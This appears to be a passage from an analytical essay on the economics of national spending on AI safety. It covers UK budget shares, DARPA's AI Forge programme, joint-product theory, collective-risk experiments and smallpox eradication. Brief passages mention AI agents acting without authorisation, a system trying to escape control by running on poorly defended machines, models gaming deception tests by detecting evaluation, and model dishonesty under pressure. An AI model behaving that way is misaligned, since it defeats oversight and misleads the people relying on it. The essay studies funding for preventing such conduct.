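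If half of the biosecurity money counts as protection for foreigners, the share of spending whose benefits stay at home falls from 71% to 51%. If all of it does, the share falls to 31%, which is the £130 million for cyber defence. Both calculations still treat all the money for the AI Security Institute as spending on a global good, which overstates the global share. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government said the institute focuses on AI risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Some of that work protects Britons from ordinary criminals and does little to prevent a worldwide disaster.

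### How national standing tilts a budget

Ignoring benefits abroad tilts a budget when programmes compete for limited money. The table compares two imaginary programmes that each cost £100 million:

| Programme | British lives saved on average | Lives saved worldwide | Benefit-cost ratio for Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences at home | 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Research that lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 1 million | 69 | 8,300 | 1.4 |

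Both programmes pass the national test. An official who could fund only one would choose the defences, although the research saves 83 times as many lives.

Free-riding also favours spending at home. If the United States would fund the same research anyway, the ratio of 1.4 for research falls towards zero. The ratio for defences stays at 2, because no foreign government is likely to repair the computers in British hospitals. If every state kept its research promises, national standing would still favour spending at home, but free-riding would not.

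The two programmes also address different dangers. Network defences are most useful against human attackers and AI agents with limited abilities. They may give no protection against a system that finds flaws faster than people can repair them. The Cyber Shield is itself a planned network of AI agents, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). If researchers do not know how to control advanced agents, they may not be able to trust the ones defending the country. Part of the shield's value therefore depends on the research it competes with for money.

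One budget is too little evidence to show that national standing caused this pattern. The Treasury announced the package two days after the PHP shutdowns, when money for cyber defence was easy to justify. Defences may also need more money than research because they involve equipment, factories and thousands of separate networks. Even an official who counted every life equally might therefore spend most of a budget on them. The chancellor, John Healey, said his approach to AI "defends our national interest", but the government did not publish a comparison of the benefits to Britons and to foreigners alongside these figures.

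Governments also prefer to regulate what they can reach at home. Narayan has promised to consider stronger protections for essential services and better reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that the plans place no obligation on developers. She told ITPro that reporting duties might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident. A government can give orders to its own water companies more easily than to a developer in California, but only the developer can correct the model that caused the damage.

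### Whether defences buy time

Supporters of a defensive budget can reply that it reduces the harm from misuse and gives researchers more time to work out how to control AI systems. The first claim is plausible, especially for biology. Better disease surveillance and faster vaccines help whichever model an attacker used, and would do the same if an AI system outside human control tried to spread a disease.

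How much this is worth depends on where the danger comes from. If misuse accounts for 0.4 percentage points of a 1% risk and loss of control for the other 0.6, a defence that removes a tenth of the misuse risk lowers the total by 0.04 points. Research would have to remove one-fifteenth of the loss-of-control risk to match that. If misuse accounts for only 0.1 points, the same defence lowers the total by 0.01 points, and research would have to remove only one-ninetieth of the loss-of-control risk. Nobody has measured these shares, so a government that funds only one kind of work is relying heavily on a guess about them.

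Recent incidents give some support to the claim that secure networks would gain Britain time. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A system trying to escape control would need computers to run on, and well-defended networks would slow it down and give people a better chance of noticing it. But it could run on poorly protected machines outside Britain instead. To gain much time, Britain would also have to help other countries secure their networks. That would mean sharing its defensive tools, so the protection would not benefit Britain alone.

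Extra time reduces the danger only if research is done during it. If research halves the remaining danger every five years, a one-year delay lowers it by about 13%. Without research, the delay gives people another year of life but leaves the danger as large as before. The prospect of buying time is therefore a better reason to fund defences alongside research than in place of it.

Blomquist and colleagues describe how national protections can lead to international ones. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the United States improved safety at home, and those improvements later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in much the same way, as countries responded to local failures and then learned from one another. Britain's incident procedures and software tools could also spread this way if they work. But this process relies on accidents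 small enough to learn from, and the first serious loss of control of an AI system may be too large.

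## Research programmes: safety work that also serves armies and industry

Research that protects everyone can also bring a separate benefit to the country that funds it. For example, a method for controlling AI agents might also make that country's naval drones more dependable. Economists call two benefits from one expense joint products. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will pay more for research that also brings this separate benefit.

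### The joint-product model

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, model a person who buys a good at price *p*. Each unit yields β units of a private benefit, which only the buyer enjoys, and γ units of a public benefit, which everyone enjoys. The buyer stops when

p = β × (value of one more unit of the private benefit) + γ × (value to the buyer of one more unit of the public benefit).

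If β is zero, only the last term is left, which gives the usual rule for a pure public good. A government that follows the same logic for AI should spend until

m + (−δ′(G) × n × v) = 1,

where *m* is the value of the national by-product from the last dollar, and the rest is its citizens' gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, as before.

In the earlier illustration, safety programmes cost $1 billion each and every programme achieves half as much as the one before. Suppose each one also gives the country that pays for it $0.6 billion of military reliability:

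| Country and programme | Gain from lower catastrophe risk | Gain with the by-product | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million people, first programme | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | Only with the by-product |
| 50 million people, third programme | $1.25 billion | $1.85 billion | Either way |
| 50 million people, fourth programme | $0.63 billion | $1.23 billion | Only with the by-product |
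| 50 million people, fifth programme | $0.31 billion | $0.91 billion | No |

For the country of 5 million, the by-product changes the decision only if it is worth between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. If it is worth less, the first programme is still too expensive. If it is worth more, the defence ministry should buy the programme for its own purposes, whatever the risk of catastrophe.

By-products also weaken free-riding, because a country cannot get them from a neighbour's spending, but they don't always end it. If a neighbour funds the first programme, the next one is worth only $0.85 billion to the country of 5 million people, so that country still doesn't fund it. Warr's result that transfers between contributors leave total spending unchanged also fails when the spending has a private benefit, as Cornes and Sandler show for national savings.

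A country may even spend more when its allies do. This can happen when the two benefits are complements, so that people with more of one will pay more for the other. Cornes and Sandler give NATO as an example. In the 1960s the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected all its members at once, so an ally could cut back as others spent more. Under the doctrine of flexible response, which they date to 1973, European members had to be ready to fight a conventional war first. Conventional troops are closer to a national good, since a division guarding one border can't guard another and its government can withdraw it. The new doctrine used both kinds of force together, so the theory predicted that allies would cut back less, or even spend more, when others raised their spending. Murdoch and Sandler tested this on nine allies and found strong support.

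Something similar might happen with AI inside an alliance, because a British system that exchanges data with American ones is more useful when both are reliable. The model fits rivals less well because it leaves out any effect of one country's private benefit on others. A more dependable weapon threatens the other side, which may respond by arming faster.

### What defence programmes pay for

AI Forge is the current American programme closest to research on AI catastrophe. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American science, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. DARPA's guide to the programme, *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 research problems in three areas: interpretability (understanding why a model acts as it does), control (making it reliably carry out what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping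 it working under deliberate attack).

Several of the problems would matter just as much to someone with no interest in defence. DARPA wants sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, designed on the assumption that the agent may be untrustworthy. It wants tests for deception and drifting goals that models cannot game by detecting that they are being tested. It also wants models that can identify the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. The armed forces want all this because their systems may act faster than people can supervise them, and because a well-contained agent cannot carry secrets between classified networks.

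The sums are small. According to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), projects will last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs (GovSignals, *About AI Forge*). Four projects at that cap would cost $6 million. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation of American lives, this spending pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 108 million, even if the armed forces gain nothing. The United States therefore hardly needs the military benefit to justify the expense, though that benefit helps to explain why a defence agency is willing to pay.

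Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead AI Forge projects, but DARPA wants participants to share the results, preferably under open-source licences. Open licences increase the global benefit, but they would also give other countries some of the military advantage that the United States gains as a by-product. The United States would still keep the trained staff and an early start.

The programme has no results to judge yet. In August 2026 its website, run by GovSignals, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. GARD, an older DARPA programme on protecting AI from deception, released its testing platform and a toolbox of attacks and defences as free software in 2021. This shows that defence money can produce tools anyone can use, but not whether those tools lowered the risk of catastrophe.

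Other DARPA programmes are further from the problem of losing control of AI. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes a programme that tries to guarantee mathematically what an AI system can do and when. In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to build and run the programme's tests (Kitware, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). Another programme, SABER, looks for weaknesses in AI on the battlefield. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that no part of the defence department had proper guidelines for certifying or using AI red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws. The agency has since given BAE Systems $3.9 million to develop the techniques (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). A further programme, CLARA, combines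 learned prediction with explicit rules for tasks such as planning and medical decisions (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*).

| Programme | Aim | Published sums | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Interpretability, control, robustness | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Direct for several problems |
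| Artificial Intelligence Quantified | Guaranteed performance | One contract of $3.7 million | Some, if the guarantees extend to advanced models |
| SABER | Finding flaws in battlefield AI | One contract of $3.9 million | Slight, since it mainly concerns human attackers |
| CLARA | High-assurance AI that follows rules | – | Slight, unless the approach can replace today's models |

Military rules create demand for safety research. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Many such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, to put principles from 2022 into practice. One of those principles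 requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. An army can't use a weapon that fails these requirements, so methods for proving reliability have military value whether or not officials worry about an AI catastrophe.

Britain has also sought industrial benefits from AI safety research. In 2024 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour in uses such as running an electricity grid. At the British value of £2 million per life, the programme breaks even if it lowers each resident's risk of death by about 1 in 2.3 million. If the industrial uses are worth £30 million to Britain, the required reduction falls by about half.

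### Whether safety pays commercially

Training on human feedback is the clearest measured example of safety research producing a commercial benefit. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as alignment research. People compared pairs of a system's attempts at a task, and the system learned to produce the kind they preferred. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3. Evaluators preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

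OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it later that year. The experiment measured which answers people liked, so it can't show how much of ChatGPT's revenue came from the method. If a government counts only benefits to its own people, the return also depends on where the companies are. A British official can count what British users gained, but not the profits of OpenAI's American shareholders.

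Commercial success also weakens the case for public money, because a company that can sell the results has reason to fund the research itself. DARPA says it chose problems that have no immediate commercial payoff and that private industry underfunds. If so, public money for this work is less likely to replace private money.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines which safety work companies have reason to pay for. In the model, a developer supplies an AI system to competing firms, for example travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Leaving out fees, each firm's cost per unit is

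cost = a + b ÷ Dᵏ,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained system, *b* sets the cost of accidents, *D* is the effective amount of safety training data, and *k* sets how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If *k* is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents. Firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because lower costs help them take customers from rivals. The developer may invest too little, since its fees recover only part of what the firms gain.

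Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where the incentives are probably worse. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets encourage care more when accidents are small or harm a company's own customers, and less when a catastrophe would harm outsiders. Companies also underfund safety research because competitors can use the results. Trout favours compulsory insurance for AI risks and works for a company that underwrites them, but the point about outsiders doesn't depend on that remedy. Companies would often do the work with the largest commercial by-products anyway.

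Governments also claim that trustworthy AI spreads faster through the economy. NSF presents this as a hypothesis of AI Forge and gives no estimate of the effect. In 2024 the British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, such as testing and certification, and valued their contribution to the economy at about £1 billion, but these figures don't measure how much faster their customers adopt AI. Tsoy finds that strict safety requirements might slow adoption, because they reduce profits. Without a comparison of similar organisations with and without such assurance, officials should not rely on faster adoption to justify a programme.

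### Present reliability and future control

A by-product can draw money away from the research that lowers the risk most. Suppose the country of 50 million can choose between two $1 billion projects:

| Project | Fall in catastrophe risk | Value to citizens | Military by-product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on loss of control | 1 in 400,000 | $1.25 billion | None | $1.25 billion |
| Battlefield reliability | 1 in 2 million | $0.25 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.45 billion |

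An official who can fund only one will choose battlefield reliability, although it lowers the risk only a fifth as much. Blomquist and colleagues similarly warn that presenting AI safety as national security can attract money but narrow the range of risks governments consider.

AI Forge shows some signs of this. DARPA repeatedly asks for controls that do not degrade mission performance. It also holds that the benefits of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use, outweigh the risks. Someone worried about loss of control may not want to use a model at all if it can change after its safety tests. The programme's sponsors include the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, so it may favour proposals with quick military uses.

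The guide's work on containment and deception is a partial reply, but nobody can tell how much money that work will receive until the first awards are made. Governments can also avoid the choice in the table by using separate budgets. Battlefield reliability is worth $1.2 billion to the armed forces, more than it costs, so the defence ministry should pay for it and leave the safety money for research on loss of control.

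### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some safety work has little effect on what AI can do. Blomquist and colleagues put shutdown mechanisms, incident procedures and tools for detecting harmful content in this group. They find it harder to separate progress in AI from alignment research, reliability improvements and scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The interpretability research in AI Forge is also hard to separate from such progress. DARPA hopes that tools for auditing a model's reasoning could also extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data.

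Even a small acceleration of dangerous AI could cancel a safety programme's benefit. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% and other research halves it every five years. A programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 removes a thousandth of the total. If it also brings dangerous systems forward by more than about 2.6 days, the lost research time adds more risk than the programme removes. The figure depends on the assumed pace of other research, but it shows why officials can't assume that faster progress is a harmless side benefit.

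People still disagree about whether safety research on human feedback sped up AI development. The method made language models more useful, and critics blame it for drawing money and competitors into the field. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that holding the method back would have hidden what the models could do and led to a more sudden jump later. If he is right, the method left only slightly less time for safety work, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

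*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) used standard tests to give each of many language models a single score for general ability, then checked how closely scores on safety tests followed it. Scores on popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgement followed it closely, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. Other measures, such as whether a model avoids flattering its users, did not improve in the same way.

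Truthfulness matters even if scores on tests of it rise closely with ability, but that correlation suggests companies will improve the scores anyway as they build better models. Public money is therefore likely to add more where scores do not rise with ability. Honesty may be one such area. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a test that asks a model what it believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. MASK measured accuracy and honesty separately, whereas earlier tests of truthfulness had mixed them together. It doesn't settle whether training a model to be honest would also make it more capable.

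### Bolder use of safer systems

Safety improvements can also encourage people to take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment in cars by driving more dangerously, and that total deaths had not fallen. Trout distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, as with the care a driver takes on each mile and the number of miles driven. Both matter for AI, because

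expected failures = number of systems × chance of failure per system.

Suppose an army has 1,000 AI systems, each with a 2 in a million chance per year of a serious failure. Better assurance halves that chance, so expected failures fall from 0.002 to 0.001 a year. If the army then buys 2,000 more systems because it trusts them, expected failures rise to 0.003 a year.

Wider use is one of AI Forge's aims. DARPA wants records of where every part of an AI system came from, so that the armed forces can deploy AI at scale quickly and confidently. It also proposes exploring designs in which only high-stakes actions need approval in advance, while auditors check samples of the rest. The faster adoption that NSF hopes for could therefore cancel some of the safety gain by increasing exposure to risk, so an appraisal that counts adoption as a benefit must also count that exposure.

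Later research on cars is more encouraging. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws had reduced deaths, and found no significant evidence that drivers had become more reckless. But drivers have a reason to be careful, because they bear much of the harm from their own crashes. A company or army that lost control of an advanced AI system would impose most of the harm on others, so it has less reason to be careful.

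The number of systems may also be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A single highly capable agent with access to military networks could add far more risk than another thousand programs that plan deliveries of spare parts. Reviewing weapons one at a time, as under Directive 3000.09, can stop an unreliable design but can miss the danger from many approved systems working together.

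## Laboratory experiments on paying to avert a shared disaster

Theory predicts that governments will free-ride most on safety research that has no military or commercial by-product. Nobody can run a controlled test of this on governments, but researchers have tested it on volunteers who stand to lose real money together.

### A known target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the members of the group kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing all their savings, with a probability that differed between groups:

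| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | Each student's average payoff if nobody pays | Payoff if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

For groups that faced a 10% risk, reaching the target would have cost each student €20 to avoid an average loss of €4. Even a group that cooperated fully should have kept its money, so these groups were not free-riding. At 90%, however, half the groups failed even though success would have left each student with five times as much, on average, as doing nothing.

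Free-riding in the usual sense does not fully explain those failures either. If the other five students had paid €100 between them, the sixth was better off paying the last €20, because keeping it would have left that student with only €4 on average. But nobody got a refund if the group fell short, so a student who doubted the others had reason to stop paying. Talking may reduce that doubt. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that even very simple messages improved results in a similar game.

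### When nobody knows how much is enough

Governments do not know how much safety spending would prevent an AI catastrophe, or exactly how much harm it would do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of each kind of uncertainty separately. They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy, but neither was binding.

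| What the students knew | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the harm did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain. The students' incentives explain why. Suppose a group needs exactly 150 chips and each member is due to buy 15 for €6. A member who buys none saves €6 but loses €0.75 in payments on the missing chips and triggers the €15 loss. Backing out therefore leaves the member worse off, even if the loss could be as low as €10.

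If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip after the 100th lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 payment, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten members together. If they bought all 200 chips, each would go home with €30, against €16 if nobody bought any. Yet each member does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others. Below 100 chips, even a cheap one costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05.

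The same gap separates unilateral from coordinated spending. With a known threshold, the last chip prevents the whole loss, so it is worth buying even for a selfish player. When the threshold is uncertain, each of a hundred chips has only a small chance of being the one that prevents the loss. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) reaches the same conclusion about treaties, provided that avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs.

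The students were more generous than the theory predicts, since selfish players facing an unknown threshold would have bought nothing. More than a third bought exactly the ten cheap chips. But 16 of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold bought too few chips to reach even the lowest possible threshold. When only the threshold was uncertain, members also broke their promises, pledging about 158 chips per group but buying 77. Among students who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

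Better science could help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds, but it would have to narrow it a great deal. With these payoffs, a €1 chip is worth its price to a selfish buyer only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* tested whether behaviour changes around such a cutoff. According to the summary in Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), no group avoided disaster when the range was 20 chips wide or more. When it was 10 chips wide, from 145 to 155, four groups in ten succeeded, half the success rate with a known threshold.

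Hurlstone and colleagues also ran a newer version of the ten-round game with 240 participants in Australia, who could make proposals and pledges. Groups that missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money. Nine in ten groups reached the target when players knew it was $120, but only three in ten paid $120 when the target could be anything from $0 to $240.

In the second result, the very wide range reduced payments but did not make cooperation collapse the way it had in the game with poker chips. Groups with the unknown target still paid $101 on average, against $119 for the others. The best amount for such a group as a whole was about $107, because complete safety would have cost every dollar its members had. Selfish players would have paid only about $11.

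Halfway through, some groups learned that the range had narrowed. When the new range was $108 to $132, seven of the ten groups paid at least $120. With only ten groups in each version, the improvement over three in ten could be due to chance, although payments in the second half did rise reliably. Only two of the ten groups paid the full $132 ($22 per player) that would have removed the risk.

### Rich and poor players

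States differ in wealth and disagree about who should pay first. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) added both features to Milinski's game, with a 50% risk of losing everything. A computer set the payments for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the poor players with €28 and the rich players with €40. After that, all six players chose their own payments.

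| | Groups that reached the target without pledges | With two rounds of non-binding pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to make success harder, but the evidence is weak. If inequality made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as five successes against two, in that direction, about one time in six. The rich players' behaviour is more informative. In the first round of free choice, they paid an average of €3.17 in unequal groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. Over the whole game, rich and poor players in the successful groups each paid about €20. In the failing groups, the rich paid about €13 and the poor about €18.

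Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor will not make up for inaction by the rich. But other experiments suggest that poorer players sometimes contribute more than their share, as the full titles of *When Fairness Is Not Enough* and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* indicate. For AI, the better-supported lesson is that a rich state that wants others to contribute may do better to pay early than to promise to match their payments later. However, groups whose rich members paid early may have been more cooperative from the start, so the early payments may not have caused their success.

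### One player who gains enough to pay alone

Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, tested Olson's idea of a privileged group in an Amsterdam laboratory. Each player in a group of three received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Every token contributed paid 0.5 tokens to each member. In the privileged groups, one member received 1.5 tokens instead, so contributing was profitable for that member.

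Privileged groups contributed an average of 26 of their 60 tokens per round, against 12.6 in ordinary groups. Nearly all the difference came from the favoured member, who gave 17 tokens. The other two gave 4.5 each, almost the same as players in ordinary groups. The game cannot test whether a large contributor discourages small ones in the way the theory predicts. In the theory, countries cut back because further spending achieves less, but in the game every token is worth the same however many others have already given.

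The favoured members gave less than would have maximised their own earnings. They tended to hold back tokens after rounds in which the others had given little, although each token they kept cost them half a token. A large state might similarly refuse to fund research that would benefit it, out of annoyance at allies who pay nothing.

In another version, players could spend one token to fine another player three. Fines raised contributions to 47 tokens in ordinary groups but only to 37 in privileged ones. That difference could be due to chance, but privileged groups clearly no longer contributed more than ordinary ones. Players with less to gain responded weakly to fines in privileged groups, perhaps because their contributions would have made the favoured member even richer. This suggests that penalty schemes led by the country with most to gain could work poorly, although this game involved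 no catastrophe, and members who fear a common disaster may resent the leader less.

### Experiments framed as AI races

In these games, a player who does not pay keeps some money but gains no power over the others, unlike a state that skips precautions in an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The company ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The probability of this loss was the share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, so a winner who had played unsafely in half the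 rounds under the 60% maximum faced a 30% risk.

The experimenters found no significant difference in how careful people were when the maximum was 90% rather than 60%, though they had predicted more care at 90%. People's general taste for risk did not predict their choices either. An analysis the experimenters had not planned in advance suggested that players reacted to their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safely, the odds that this player would switch to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafely. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

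These are associations, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against concluding that one choice caused the next. The game also has no shared disaster, because a careless winner harms nobody else. The results support the worry that rivals copy each other's recklessness, but they cannot show whether rivals would do so if one company's accident could ruin both.

Role-playing exercises resemble politics more closely than laboratory experiments do, but they are less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games between states and companies in which cooperation was a major challenge. In most of the games, states raced indirectly, by backing, funding or buying from their own companies.

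Researchers have also had language models play these games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses Milinski's stakes and target with a 90% risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race game to more than two companies and finds that leading models follow more extreme policies than people do. These models are therefore poor substitutes for human players, let alone governments.

### From students to states

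How a student plays with €40 is weak evidence of how a finance ministry would act, because officials spend other people's money, take advice and answer to voters. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski 2015) made the game slightly more realistic by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, but these were still small groups of volunteers. The relative cost also differs, since success in the 2008 game took half of each player's money, whereas a government could multiply its AI safety budget many times over and still spend a tiny fraction of national income.

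The players also knew the exact risk and knew that reaching the target would remove it, whereas governments know neither of these things about AI. If reaching €120 in the 2008 game had only some chance of working, and the original risk otherwise remained, paying €20 each would have been worthwhile only if the chance of success was at least 11% at a 90% risk, or at least 67% at a 60% risk. Doubt about whether safety research works can therefore justify not paying even when everyone else can be trusted to pay, and pledges do not remove that doubt.

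The unknown threshold is the closest parallel with AI, but its effect depends on a country's size. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% and would disappear once the world had spent some unknown amount between zero and $1 trillion, with every amount equally likely. Each $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which, as in the earlier illustration, is worth $34 billion to a country of 340 million people and $0.5 billion to one of 5 million. If no other country pays, the large country should still keep paying, but the small one should pay nothing.

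All ten players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were in the small country's position, since each got back only €0.20 from a €1 chip. The collapse they observed is therefore a better guide to how small states will behave than to how the United States or China will. The small country's spending would pay for itself only if scientists narrowed the range to less than $500 billion or other countries shared the cost.

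## Historical cases of states paying for global protection

Governments have faced the same problem as the volunteers in these experiments, with far more money and lives at stake. Enough figures survive from several past programmes to compare what a state paid with what its own citizens gained, and to judge whether it would have paid alone.

### Smallpox

In 1967 smallpox infected 10 to 15 million people and killed up to 2 million, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries no longer had the disease, but they kept vaccinating in case travellers brought it back. *Lessons and Benefits* (Fenner et al., 1988) puts the cost of these precautions to the United States at $150 million in 1968. Vaccination also killed nine Americans that year.

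The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1967, and the last natural outbreak ended ten years later. The campaign cost about $300 million, of which countries where smallpox was still spreading paid roughly $200 million and international donors paid $98 million. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, asks whether the United States could have justified paying the donors' whole share. For the United States, saving $150 million a year forever is worth $5 billion at a discount rate of 3%, which is 50 times the donors' share. At 7%, the higher American rate, it is still worth 21 times that share.

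The United States paid about a third of the donors' share of the campaign to eradicate smallpox. GAO's *Infectious Diseases*, a 1998 report to Congress, puts American spending on the campaign overseas at $130 million in 1997 prices. Smallpox control at home had cost $610 million a year in the same prices, so ending it recovered the contribution in about 11 weeks. Fenner and colleagues cite a shorter time, 26 days, but at savings of $150 million a year that implies a contribution of only $11 million, so the estimate probably leaves out some American spending.

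The campaign was often short of money, and Sweden and other donors had to fill the gaps. In theory, free-riding should not have been a problem, because the United States gained enough to pay the donors' whole bill. Barrett suggests that Washington hoped others would contribute, or thought that countries sharing the benefits should share the costs. The savings were also spread so thinly that no group lobbied for them. Fenner and colleagues add that governments get less thanks for prevention than for treatment, because few people notice an illness they never had.

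Sweden's own interest was less clear. If its 8 million people each saved $0.25 to $0.75 a year, the range Fenner and colleagues use for industrialised countries, the savings had a present value of $67 million to $200 million at a 3% discount rate. Sweden might not have gained enough to justify paying $98 million alone, but it had good reason to pay a share.

The United States seems to have joined the campaign to eradicate smallpox for reasons other than a calculation of national benefit. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958, and the United States at first opposed a later plan to intensify the campaign. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with D. A. Henderson, who led the intensified campaign, describes what changed. American officials were planning to supply measles vaccine to West Africa, and Henderson's team proposed adding smallpox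 vaccine, which cost only a cent or two per dose. President Johnson approved $35 million over five years as a contribution to a United Nations initiative. In 1966 the WHO's members passed the global plan with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

### Diseases that survived

Earlier campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed. According to Henderson and Klepac, the malaria campaign alone cost more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, about 25 times what donors gave to fight smallpox. The smallpox campaign succeeded mainly because the disease was easier to eradicate. Smallpox caused an obvious rash and had no animal host, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave lasting protection even in hot climates. Malaria had no effective vaccine, and some mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides.

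The savings from one successful campaign can exceed the cost of an expensive failure. If the United States had funded the whole malaria campaign and the donors' share of the smallpox campaign, the $5 billion it saved from smallpox eradication would still have been nearly twice the combined cost. But the malaria failure also made donors more reluctant, and some agencies refused on principle to support another eradication campaign, which hindered the work on smallpox.

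In other cases the richest state gained too little to make much effort. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, describes a campaign to rid the Americas of the mosquito that spreads yellow fever. The campaign received little support in the United States, and the mosquito returned. Eradicating measles would also save Americans relatively little. GAO estimated that they would save only $50 million a year on vaccine, because doctors would still have to give the mumps and rubella vaccines that come in the same injection.

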